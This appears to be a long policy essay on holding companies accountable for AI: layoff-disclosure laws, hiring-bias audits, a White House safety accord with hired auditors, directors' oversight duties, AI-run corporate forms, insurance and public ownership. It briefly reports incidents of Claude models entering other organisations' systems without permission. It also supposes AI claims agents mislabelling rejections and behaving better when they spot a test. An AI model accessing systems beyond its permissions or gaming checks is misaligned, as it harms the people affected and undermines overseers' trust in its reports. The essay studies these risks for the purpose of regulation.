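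Pay gaps between men and women narrowed in Denmark and Britain when companies had to produce and disclose the figures themselves. From 2006, Denmark required companies with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics for men and women. Bennedsen, Simintzi, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon compared companies just above that size with slightly smaller ones and found that the gap fell by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier size, at the companies that had to report, mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. Duchini, Simion, Turrell and Blundell found that a British law requiring employers with 250 or more staff to publish their gaps closed about 19% of the gap, also by slowing men's pay growth.

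In Austria, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha found that a comparable law had no detectable effect on the gender pay gap, and their estimates rule out a reduction of more than 0.4 percentage points. Austrian employers gave the report to their staff, who faced a fine if they passed it on. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish figures also stayed mainly within the company. But employees can do little with the figures if they may not compare them with another employer's or share them with a journalist.

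Danish and British employers narrowed the gap in the way that cost them least, and employers might respond to compulsory reports on AI in the same way. If a law made them publish layoffs caused by AI, the cheapest response would be to lay off fewer people and stop replacing those who leave, and employment would fall just as far. American payroll data already suggest that AI affects young workers mostly through reduced hiring, so a report that counted only layoffs would leave out the main change.

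### New York City's hiring audits

New York City wrote one of the first laws to require published audits of AI systems. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

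In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city requires an audit only when an employer uses a tool that replaces human judgment or carries more weight than anything else in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that a manager can overrule, or is hiding a bad result. Lawyers have reason to advise silence, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

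In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, and it had received two in two years. That isn't surprising, since an applicant who never received a notice doesn't know that a machine rejected her. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

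The comptroller's result is the more worrying of the two because it compares two inspections of the same companies. Few audits appeared online partly because the law let employers exempt themselves, but the agency also missed problems that other officials found.

### The question that every employer answers "no"

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether large layoffs are tied to automation. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers to notify the state and their workers 90 days before a large layoff. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), the question is a checkbox on the notice form, and New York is the first state to ask it. Employers that check the box for "technological innovation or automation" must also name the technology.

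By mid-May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them, all of which had talked about adopting AI tools. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that the count was still zero on December 3.

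Nationally, by contrast, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same part of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The firm's chief revenue officer told Giella that insurers were among the employers citing AI in November.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If AI had contributed to layoffs at only one in twenty of those 160 companies, and all of them had answered honestly, the chance that none would tick the box is less than one in 3,000. However, the national count covers jobs, and a few huge announcements can account for many of them, so the share of companies involved could be smaller. If it were one in a hundred, there would be about a one in five chance of no ticks even with honest answers. The New York figure therefore can't show how many layoffs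 AI caused, but if AI has played even a modest part, it is unlikely that the companies all reported honestly and completely.

The national count is also biased, because employers probably understate AI's role to the government and overstate it to investors. A chief executive who tells investors that AI lets the company manage with fewer people sounds forward-looking, even if sales are falling. The same statement on a government form draws attention from unions and reporters and doesn't raise the share price.

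Suppose the insurer lays off 300 of the 900 claims handlers at an office in New York. Over the past year, its AI agents have taken on half of the office's claims, and it has lost a contract to process claims for another company. The personnel manager gives "contract termination" as the reason and leaves the automation box empty. She can defend that answer because the lost contract was real and the form sets no threshold for how much automation must contribute to a layoff before she has to check the box. The labor department can't contradict her because it has only her form.

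The National Law Review notes that New York changed its WARN form without amending the law behind it. Employers may therefore be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs or just a contributing one. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, but even lawyers who agree can't point to a definition of automation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

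The insurer could also avoid filing the form. Under the thresholds Gutstein and Uddin list, a layoff within 30 days counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of those at the site. The insurer would meet neither threshold if it dismissed 240 of its 900 handlers, or if it waited for 300 to retire or resign instead of laying anyone off.

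### Asking for more than a tick

Other states have addressed AI in their layoff-notice laws. California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026, and from July 2027 the state's employers must give notice when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. Giella adds that the state will publish a quarterly summary. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties, so an employer could still cut staff gradually without reporting. Connecticut's law, in force since October, also links layoff notices to AI.

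New York's legislature has passed a much more demanding bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would apply to companies with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded companies doing business in the state, whatever their size. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what they would have to report each year: employees displaced, hours cut, jobs created, positions left empty because of AI, the purpose of each use of AI, and how people oversee it. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by late August, when its sponsors and several unions urged her to.

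The bill's wording covers some of what the checkbox misses. The National Law Review reports that employers would have to estimate jobs affected "in whole or in part" by AI, so the insurer would have to count its 300 handlers even if a lost contract also played a role. It would also have to count the handlers it never replaced. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) gives the fine for not reporting as $500 a day. A company that never filed would owe $182,500 a year, perhaps the cost of employing two claims handlers.

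U.S. Congress' proposed *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* would collect figures more often, requiring employers to report to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The bill would initially cover listed companies and federal agencies, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results, according to The National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The House version counts retraining only if it is "substantially due to" AI, which gives employers more room to leave cases out than New York's "in part". Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill in 2025, and members of both parties introduced the House version in June 2026. But Warner and another Republican have also sponsored U.S. Senate's *To provide for voluntary disclosure by developers and users of artificial intelligence* (2026),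 which would let companies choose whether to report.

Opponents of the New York bill have a fair complaint about measurement. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* objects to an "intensive" annual report, and a state senator argued that AI's effect is hard to identify. To report how many jobs AI eliminated, the insurer must guess how many people it would have employed without AI, and two honest managers could give very different answers.

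A better form would ask mainly for information the insurer already has. The insurer could report how many claims were settled by AI agents and how many by people, how often each rejected a claim, how many rejections customers appealed, and how many employees it had. Economists could then estimate AI's effect on jobs by comparing companies. Liu, who writes about robots, proposes similar reports on where companies use autonomous machines and which tasks those machines take over. In a warehouse, robots may start carrying goods while people keep picking and packing them. Employment statistics would miss this change because every worker keeps a job, but hours and bargaining power may already be changing.

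### Auditors whom the company hires

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which covers companies that build AI and relies on outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Companies should set up controls on what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to recheck them, and have a committee of independent directors receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

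On December 3 the companies agreed to form the teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. A company that quietly missed a deadline would risk only the White House's disapproval, though a listed company that lied to investors about its audit could be sued under securities law.

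None of the accord's four layers requires an auditor to publish its findings. The accord addresses dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into other computers, so an auditor could approve all of a company's controls without asking how its models affect employees or insurance customers.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one whose findings it dislikes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in an experiment on 473 plants. Auditors in the usual system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from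 a common fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The accord's auditors will have reputations to protect, and a large accounting firm may be more careful than a small pollution-testing business. But a model's behavior is much harder to measure than smoke, which gives auditors more room to favor the companies they audit. If the six companies paid into a common fund and a government body assigned the auditors, the audits would be far more credible and cost the companies about the same.

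### What voters, workers and courts can do with the facts

The best reason for compulsory disclosure is that every other way of holding an institution to account depends on facts. Voters can't judge whether a government should tax AI or pay for retraining if nobody knows how many jobs have gone. Sara Jacobs, one of the federal bill's sponsors in the House, said of AI's effect on work that "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent". A union that learns in March that the insurer left 80 positions empty can raise it in that year's pay talks. A rejected customer who sues needs evidence that her case wasn't a one-off mistake, and the insurer holds nearly all of that evidence.

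Compulsory disclosure matters because voluntary reports tend to omit embarrassing information. A Delaware public benefit corporation can send its report to shareholders alone, and large fund managers have given little support to shareholder proposals for reports on AI. A law would require disclosure without a shareholder vote, and companies with something to hide would have to report the same figures as the rest.

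Disclosure can also lead to firmer commitments. The accord says that companies should ensure their models don't access technical systems in unintended ways. According to Mascellino, that language followed a series of incident reports from three signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The reports may not have caused the commitment, but the White House could hardly have asked for it without knowing about such incidents.

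### When a report takes the place of a rule

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that legislators choose disclosure because it looks like action and offends few people. Companies prefer it to a ban, and consumer groups would rather have it than nothing. Most people then ignore the forms, as they do a website's terms of use. Worse, a company that has disclosed a harmful practice can say that its customers knew about it.

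An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) suggests that disclosure can make conduct worse. Advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. On average, those advisers suggested about $20 when they kept their incentive secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it. They seem to have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The stakes were tiny and the advisers weren't professionals, so we can't predict from this result how an insurer would behave, but it is evidence against assuming that a warning is always harmless.

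Disclosure seems to crowd out stronger rules less reliably than Ben-Shahar and Schneider fear, though the evidence from New York is mixed. The checkbox made the state appear to be monitoring AI layoffs but produced no information about them. Legislators still passed the more detailed reporting bill the next year. They also introduced a bill that would give workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued work, pay or retraining, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for employers that willfully ignored it. In California, the layoff notice was one of four bills on AI at work that the governor signed together.

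Liu suggests a useful test of whether governments are responding or just watching, which counts a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, starts a formal review, or delivers money or help to the people affected. Public statements and early consultations don't count. A disclosure law could specify the required response in advance. For example, if people reversed more than 10% of the insurer's rejections in a quarter, the law could require human review of every rejection until the rate fell. The insurer would then have a reason to discourage appeals, so the regulator would have to choose some of the reviewed claims itself.

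A more basic problem is that disclosure gives people information but no new power. The mines became safer because shareholders could sell their shares or replace managers. Employers may have narrowed their pay gaps partly because they needed women to keep working for them. If the insurer no longer needs claims handlers, it can tell them exactly how many it has replaced without losing anything. Reports to workers will probably become less effective as automation spreads, while those that give regulators, courts or investors grounds to act should stay effective for longer.

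### Who checks a report that an AI system wrote?

The insurer's AI agents keep the record of each claim, and another AI system could turn several million of these records into the annual report. If the agents label doubtful rejections "withdrawn by customer", the report will repeat the error even if it summarizes the records accurately. An auditor that uses AI to read the records may make the same mistake, especially if its software runs on the same model as the insurer's.

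Even without AI, self-reported figures can improve more than the conditions they measure. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and the reported totals fell steeply. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared those reports with readings from the government's own air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings did not fall nearly as much as the releases that factories reported.

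A regulator can check claims in a similar way without reading all of them. Suppose the insurer rejects a million claims a year. The regulator draws 1,000 of them at random and asks experienced people to decide them afresh. If 5% of all the rejections were wrong, the estimate from the sample would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of that figure. At an hour per file, one person could review them all in about six months. The regulator chooses the files after the decisions are made, so the agents can't behave better for the test, as they might if they recognised a practice case.

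For this to work, the insurer must keep the original records, including the customer's messages and photographs, and must not choose the sample. The reviewers need to know what a fair decision looks like, so the state may have to keep training and employing claims handlers after insurers stop doing so.

A random sample would probably still miss rare abuses. If the agents mistreated one rejected customer in every 10,000, a hundred people would suffer each year, but the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. It would also leave out anyone who gave up before receiving a decision. To find those people, the regulator would have to write to policyholders who had reported a flood and ask what happened next.

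## Who is legally answerable when AI systems make the company's decisions?

If a regulator found that an insurer's AI agents had wrongly rejected thousands of claims, it would want to hold somebody responsible. The agents have no savings to pay damages from and no careers to lose. A court can make the insurer pay, but the money then comes from shareholders or policyholders, and the people who set the agents' targets may lose nothing. Company law therefore also places duties on a company's leaders, especially its directors. Those duties were hard to enforce even when human staff made all the decisions.

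### Delegating without abdicating

Under Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company or directs its management, and every director must be a natural person (a human being), so an AI system can't be a director. But this rule doesn't limit how much work the directors may delegate. The board of a large insurer, which has always reviewed few claims itself, may delegate them to AI agents as it once did to a claims department.

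Directors may not abdicate, which means giving up their authority to decide. Delaware's Supreme Court considered what counts as abdication in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications had promised its chief executive a payout of perhaps $20 million if the board interfered unreasonably with his running of the company. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated because they could hardly afford to overrule him. The court disagreed because the directors had kept the power to overrule him, even though they had made it expensive to use.

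An insurer that has dismissed all its claims handlers is in a similar position. Its board can order the agents to stop, but then nobody would be left to settle claims. Under the DSC ruling, relying on the agents this heavily would probably not count as abdication. A contract that let an outside supplier set the insurer's claims policy for ten years, with no way for the board to end it, would be a clearer breach. The rule protects the board's legal power to intervene, even if using it would cripple the company.

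Directors also have a defense if they relied in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so a report directly from an AI system may not qualify. The board can get around this by having an officer present the report. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that AI makes errors that users can't spot without expertise and a lot of careful thought. The officer may be no better than the directors at finding these errors.

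### The duty to keep watch

Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting whether the company obeys the law, and must respond to the warnings they receive. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients.

A shareholder can prove a breach by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and knowingly ignored what it revealed. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* explains that she must show bad faith in both cases, so carelessness isn't enough. She must also set out specific facts before she can question any witnesses. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited the records she can inspect to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. If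 she wins, the damages normally go to the company, because she is suing on its behalf.

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge who wrote the Caremark opinion, who called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Some claims get past the first stage. In September 2025 a court let one proceed against former directors and officers of the drugmaker Teligent over compliance with drug safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Another, about sexual misconduct, survived in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes such suits as "famously daunting to prove".

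Two cases against Boeing's directors illustrate what the duty achieves. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued, complaining that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A judge let the claim proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. By then Boeing had created a safety committee. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet over Portland, Oregon, and shareholders sued again, alleging dozens of missed warnings. The judge dismissed this second case in August 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that the case failed because the board had robust reporting and had used its judgment about how to respond.

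The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system, but a much weaker reason to make sure it works. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI as of mid-May 2026. An insurer's board that never discussed its AI claims agents would be at some risk. A board that received a monthly AI-written summary would be much safer, even if the summary left out the worst cases, because directors can't knowingly ignore a warning they never received. Bongiorno and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell why an AI system acted as it did, which complicates monitoring.

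The duty also mainly concerns lawbreaking. Delaware judges have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses. If the agents wrongly rejected valid claims, the company would be breaking its contracts and perhaps insurance law. But a shareholder would have little basis for suing the directors if the agents used every lawful means to discourage people from claiming.

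### Can employees enforce a duty to consider them?

Outside Delaware, some company laws require directors to consider employees as well as shareholders. In *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) compares countries whose company law descends from Britain's and asks whether these laws help workers whose jobs a board gives to AI.

| Approach | Countries | How directors treat employees' interests |
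|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Ireland, Australia, South Africa | They may consider them, though the statute doesn't mention them |
| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | They must "have regard to" them while pursuing shareholders' long-term interests |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | The statute expressly lets them consider them |
| Stakeholder value | India | They must act in employees' interests as well as shareholders', with no order of priority |

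These differences matter less in practice because employees can rarely sue. Ahern concludes that a British board that replaces staff with AI is probably safe if its minutes show that it considered employees "in even the most cursory fashion". The environmental group ClientEarth bought shares in Shell and challenged its directors over climate change. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to let the case proceed, treating the balance between competing interests as a commercial decision for the board.

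None of the countries in Ahern's comparison both imposes a strong duty on directors towards employees and gives employees a clear way to enforce it. India's statute names employees among the people directors must serve but doesn't let them bring a claim on the company's behalf unless they own shares. South African trade unions can bring such a claim, but the directors' duty there doesn't mention employees. New Zealand's government has proposed to repeal its provision, which dates only from 2023.

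Ahern argues that directors should go beyond what the law requires because they will otherwise damage morale and the company's reputation. She says they should consult staff early and retrain those they can. One of her examples is Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had to reverse a plan to replace 45 call-center workers with a chatbot. But the workers' union had also taken that dispute to a tribunal, so public embarrassment wasn't the only pressure. Ahern also notes that some companies deliberately understate their use of AI to avoid scrutiny, which is another way to protect a reputation. Morale also matters less to a board that expects to employ very few people.

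### When the chief executive asks an AI instead of the board

Directors can't oversee what they don't know about, and much of what they know comes from the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how AI could reduce the information directors get from the chief executive.

In the model, a chief executive looks for deals and then assesses them. If a deal is too difficult for her to assess, she can ask the board, which knows more than she does. But asking reveals that she is weaker than the directors thought, and a tough board will replace her. Shareholders set her bonus and choose how likely the board is to be tough, which Ferreira and Li call its independence. If the board is too tough, she will keep quiet. Shareholders then lose the board's advice and don't find out that they need a better chief executive.

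As a hypothetical example, suppose a good deal earns the company $100 million, the effort of finding one costs the chief executive the equivalent of $1.25 million, and keeping her job is worth $3 million to her. The board can rescue 60% of the deals she can't assess. If her bonus is $2.5 million, the board's help is worth an average of $1.5 million to her. She will ask for it as long as her chance of dismissal is no more than 50%, because a 50% chance of losing a job worth $3 million is an expected loss of $1.5 million.

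Now she gets an AI adviser that can rescue 20% of those deals without anyone knowing she needed help. The board's help is worth only $1 million more to her than the AI's, so she will ask the board only if her chance of dismissal is at most one in three. Because her job is safer, shareholders can motivate her with a smaller bonus, about $2.1 million. The smaller bonus reduces what she gains by asking, so the limit falls to 28%.

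| Who has AI | Deals the board can rescue | Deals her AI can rescue | Bonus | Highest chance of dismissal at which she still asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 0% | $2.5 million | 50% |
| Chief executive | 60% | 20% | $2.1 million | 28% |
| Chief executive and board | 80% | 20% | $2.1 million | 42% |

Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which keeps some chief executives it ought to replace. The company loses money because the chief executive could use the AI to replace the board's advice, even though she never does. Ferreira and Li also consider AI that makes her better at assessing deals herself, which makes the company more valuable but again leads to smaller bonuses and a friendlier board.

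Giving AI to the board partly reverses the fall in the limit. In the last row, AI improves the directors' advice by as much as the chief executive's private adviser can offer, and the limit rises back to 42%. It would return to 50% only if AI helped the directors considerably more than it helped her. In the model, the board gains nothing from AI that sometimes detects a problem before she reports it, because shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough for her to report problems herself. Detection would help if it produced proof that she had hidden something and her contract penalised her for it.

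Several assumptions limit what the model can predict: the board acts as one person, shareholders can freely choose how independent it is, and a chief executive's use of AI is always private. In practice, American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, so a company that wanted a friendlier board would have to find sympathetic people who met the formal test of independence. A company could also let directors read a record of its chief executive's AI consultations, which would remove much of the secrecy the result depends on.

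The model also assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI. If that stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to ask the directors for help, and the directors lose this way of learning about problems. AI systems have improved quickly enough that some boards may already be in this position on technical questions.

Nobody has yet tested Ferreira and Li's predictions that AI use by chief executives leads to less independent boards, fewer dismissals and lower incentive pay. Comparing companies with and without AI wouldn't settle the matter, because AI can also make the rest of a company more productive. Researchers would need an event that changed only the chief executive's access to AI. For example, some banks might, for legal reasons, bar top executives from using AI on confidential deals while other staff kept using it. If Ferreira and Li are right, those banks' boards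 should stay more independent than the boards of similar banks without the ban.

### A company with nobody in it

Ferreira and Li's company still has a human chief executive and human owners. In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already permit a company with neither. He based his argument on the limited liability company (LLC), a business form that lets the owners, called members, write most of the company's rules. An LLC doesn't need a board, so the requirement that directors be human doesn't apply.

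A founder would create an LLC and adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides. She would then resign as its only member. Under a model law that many states have copied, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. But this rule isn't on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so Bayern argued that the agreement could let the company continue. The AI system would then control a company that could own property, sign contracts and sue.

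Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that a court would accept Bayern's reading. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is odd for one to bind a company that has no members. Legislators also plainly expected LLCs to have owners. The company would face practical obstacles too, since a bank generally has to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, and an insurer needs a license. Bayern's reading is clever but uncertain, and a legislature could rule it out by requiring every LLC to have a human owner, directly or indirectly.

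If the plan worked, a court could still take the company's money, but nobody could vote to change its policy, and there would be no director to remove. A founder could also legally get nearly the same result by keeping her membership and never looking at what the company does.

### Registered companies for AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that AI systems will run companies and propose a legal form for such companies. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and AI agents would manage it. Unlike Bayern's company, it would need human owners, whose names it would disclose when it registered.

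Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and an action would count as the company's only if an agent signed it with that key or with a more limited token. One agent might have permission to read a customer's file, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its signature and permissions against a public registry in a fraction of a second. If something went wrong, an investigator could trace the action back to the A-corp and its owners. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to check that they do.

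A-corps are also meant to influence the AI systems directly. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If a court takes an A-corp's assets after it causes harm, the agents running it can do less, so they have a reason to avoid harm and to exclude other agents that might cause it. This requires AI systems to plan ahead and respond to penalties, but not to have feelings. An agent that could achieve its goal before any court acted would have little reason to avoid harm.

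The registry would be most useful when responsibility is hard to trace. The woman with the flooded kitchen already knows which insurer to sue, because its name is on her policy. But if the insurer's agent hired a second agent to inspect her photographs, and the second consulted a third, the signatures could show which of them wrongly called the damage old, though not necessarily why.

Knowing who owns an A-corp is less useful if the owner can't pay. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could make an owner pay more if she committed fraud or gave the A-corp too little money for its business, but such cases can be slow and uncertain. Owners would also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but an owner who gave her agents more freedom might find it easier to argue that she couldn't have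 prevented it. Requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital, which would rise with the harm it could do, would reduce both problems.

Arbel and colleagues also answer the charge that A-corps, by letting AI systems accumulate wealth, would speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their first reply is that AI will earn large returns anyway, and without A-corps much of the money may go to a few AI developers. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, perhaps as a basic income. People would also keep their votes, and could use them to ban A-corps from critical industries or limit their size.

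This is a good answer to the fear that the A-corp would create a new problem. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that governments will keep responding to voters once governments no longer depend on people's work. A state that drew most of its revenue from A-corps might hesitate to restrict them, much as an oil state hesitates to restrict drilling. The registry would still give the state better information about what it was taxing than it would have if the same agents worked anonymously.

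### Making a named manager responsible

Britain's financial regulators require banks and insurers to name a senior manager for each important part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can punish the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and doesn't have to prove bad faith. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system run by another company in its group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the other company was ready.

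That case is a useful precedent for AI because the manager was responsible for technology that somebody else operated. Delaware took a small step in the same direction in 2023. In a McDonald's case listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a court let shareholders bring an oversight claim against a senior officer as well as directors. An insurer's head of claims could therefore face a similar suit, though shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

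A company could name a manager who takes the blame but can't control its AI agents. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. To prevent this, the manager should have the power to stop the agents, a budget for independent tests and direct access to the board. She should also be senior enough that stopping them wouldn't end her career.

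### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every company that uses AI for important decisions to buy insurance against the harm it causes. Victims would get paid even if the company went bankrupt, and careless companies would have a reason to improve if insurers charged them more. The requirement would be especially useful for thinly funded A-corps.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Boeing's directors didn't pay their own settlement, and the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose when American states made drivers buy insurance. AI risks are also hard to price, because one faulty model could cause the same error at hundreds of companies on the same day. An insurer then couldn't count on good results at one company to balance bad ones at another. Some American insurers have already sought approval for policies that exclude claims involving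 AI. A law could make the company bear part of each loss and limit public money to losses too large for private insurers.

Insurance would do little for people who never claim compensation. A customer who wrongly loses $2,000 may not sue, and an insurer that bases premiums on past lawsuits would then treat the company as safe.

### A duty to the person the decision affects

The most direct reform would make a company owe a duty of fair treatment to anyone its AI systems make an important decision about, and let that person sue if the company breaches it. The woman with the flooded kitchen could then sue the company herself, instead of depending on a shareholder who happened to care about her.

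A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, shows what such a duty could add. In 2023 the families of two patients alleged that the company had used an algorithm to cut off payment for the patients' nursing care against their doctors' advice. The company says the tool doesn't decide who gets coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, largely because policy documents had said that doctors or other clinical staff would make coverage decisions. An insurer could avoid that argument by changing its documents, but a legal duty would apply whatever the documents said.

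European data protection law gives people some rights to contest important, fully automated decisions by companies and to request human review. A company may try to avoid the law by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. A better rule would apply whenever an AI system largely determined the result, and would require the company to prove that the decision was fair, because the company holds the records.

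The duty would work best if people could sue together. If the insurer rejects a million claims a year and wrongly denies $2,000 in 5% of them, its customers lose $100 million a year. Few lawyers would take one of those cases for a share of $2,000, but many would take all 50,000 together.

Insurers could fairly object that customers' interests conflict. An insurer that feared lawsuits might pay doubtful or fraudulent claims and charge everyone more. The law could limit this by requiring a fair process and a correct reading of the policy, but not generosity. Courts would still need original records and experienced reviewers, as would a regulator checking a sample of claims.

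Such a duty would also make directors' existing duties more useful. Once the law required automated decisions to be fair, unfair ones would count as lawbreaking, which directors must try in good faith to detect. A board that ignored credible evidence of 50,000 wrongful rejections would then risk a lawsuit from shareholders as well as from customers.

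## Could public ownership do what votes and duties cannot?

A legal duty of fair treatment would let the woman with the flooded kitchen sue her insurer over one decision. Ownership would give her a lasting claim on the company, even if she had never worked there or needed a payout. Savers in index funds already have such a claim, and public wealth funds, pledges of company stock and some cooperatives would extend it to people without the savings to invest.

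Ownership can bring income, control or both. In 1989 the economist James Meade proposed that the state own about half of the country's company shares, share the returns among citizens and leave management in private hands. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it too gave up most of the control. By contrast, Anthropic's trust holds a share that elects most of the directors but earns nothing. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as a goal in its own right, with its own methods.

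Suppose a public fund owned half of the insurer and divided its dividends equally among everyone in the country. The payments might help the woman if she lost her job, but they wouldn't change how the insurer handled her claim. Somebody would have to use the fund's shareholder votes to change that.

### Alaska's yearly check

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties to go into the fund and bars the state from spending the principal. The governor appoints the six trustees, two of whom are cabinet members, and the trustees hire the managers. Since 1982, nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, has been able to claim an equal dividend.

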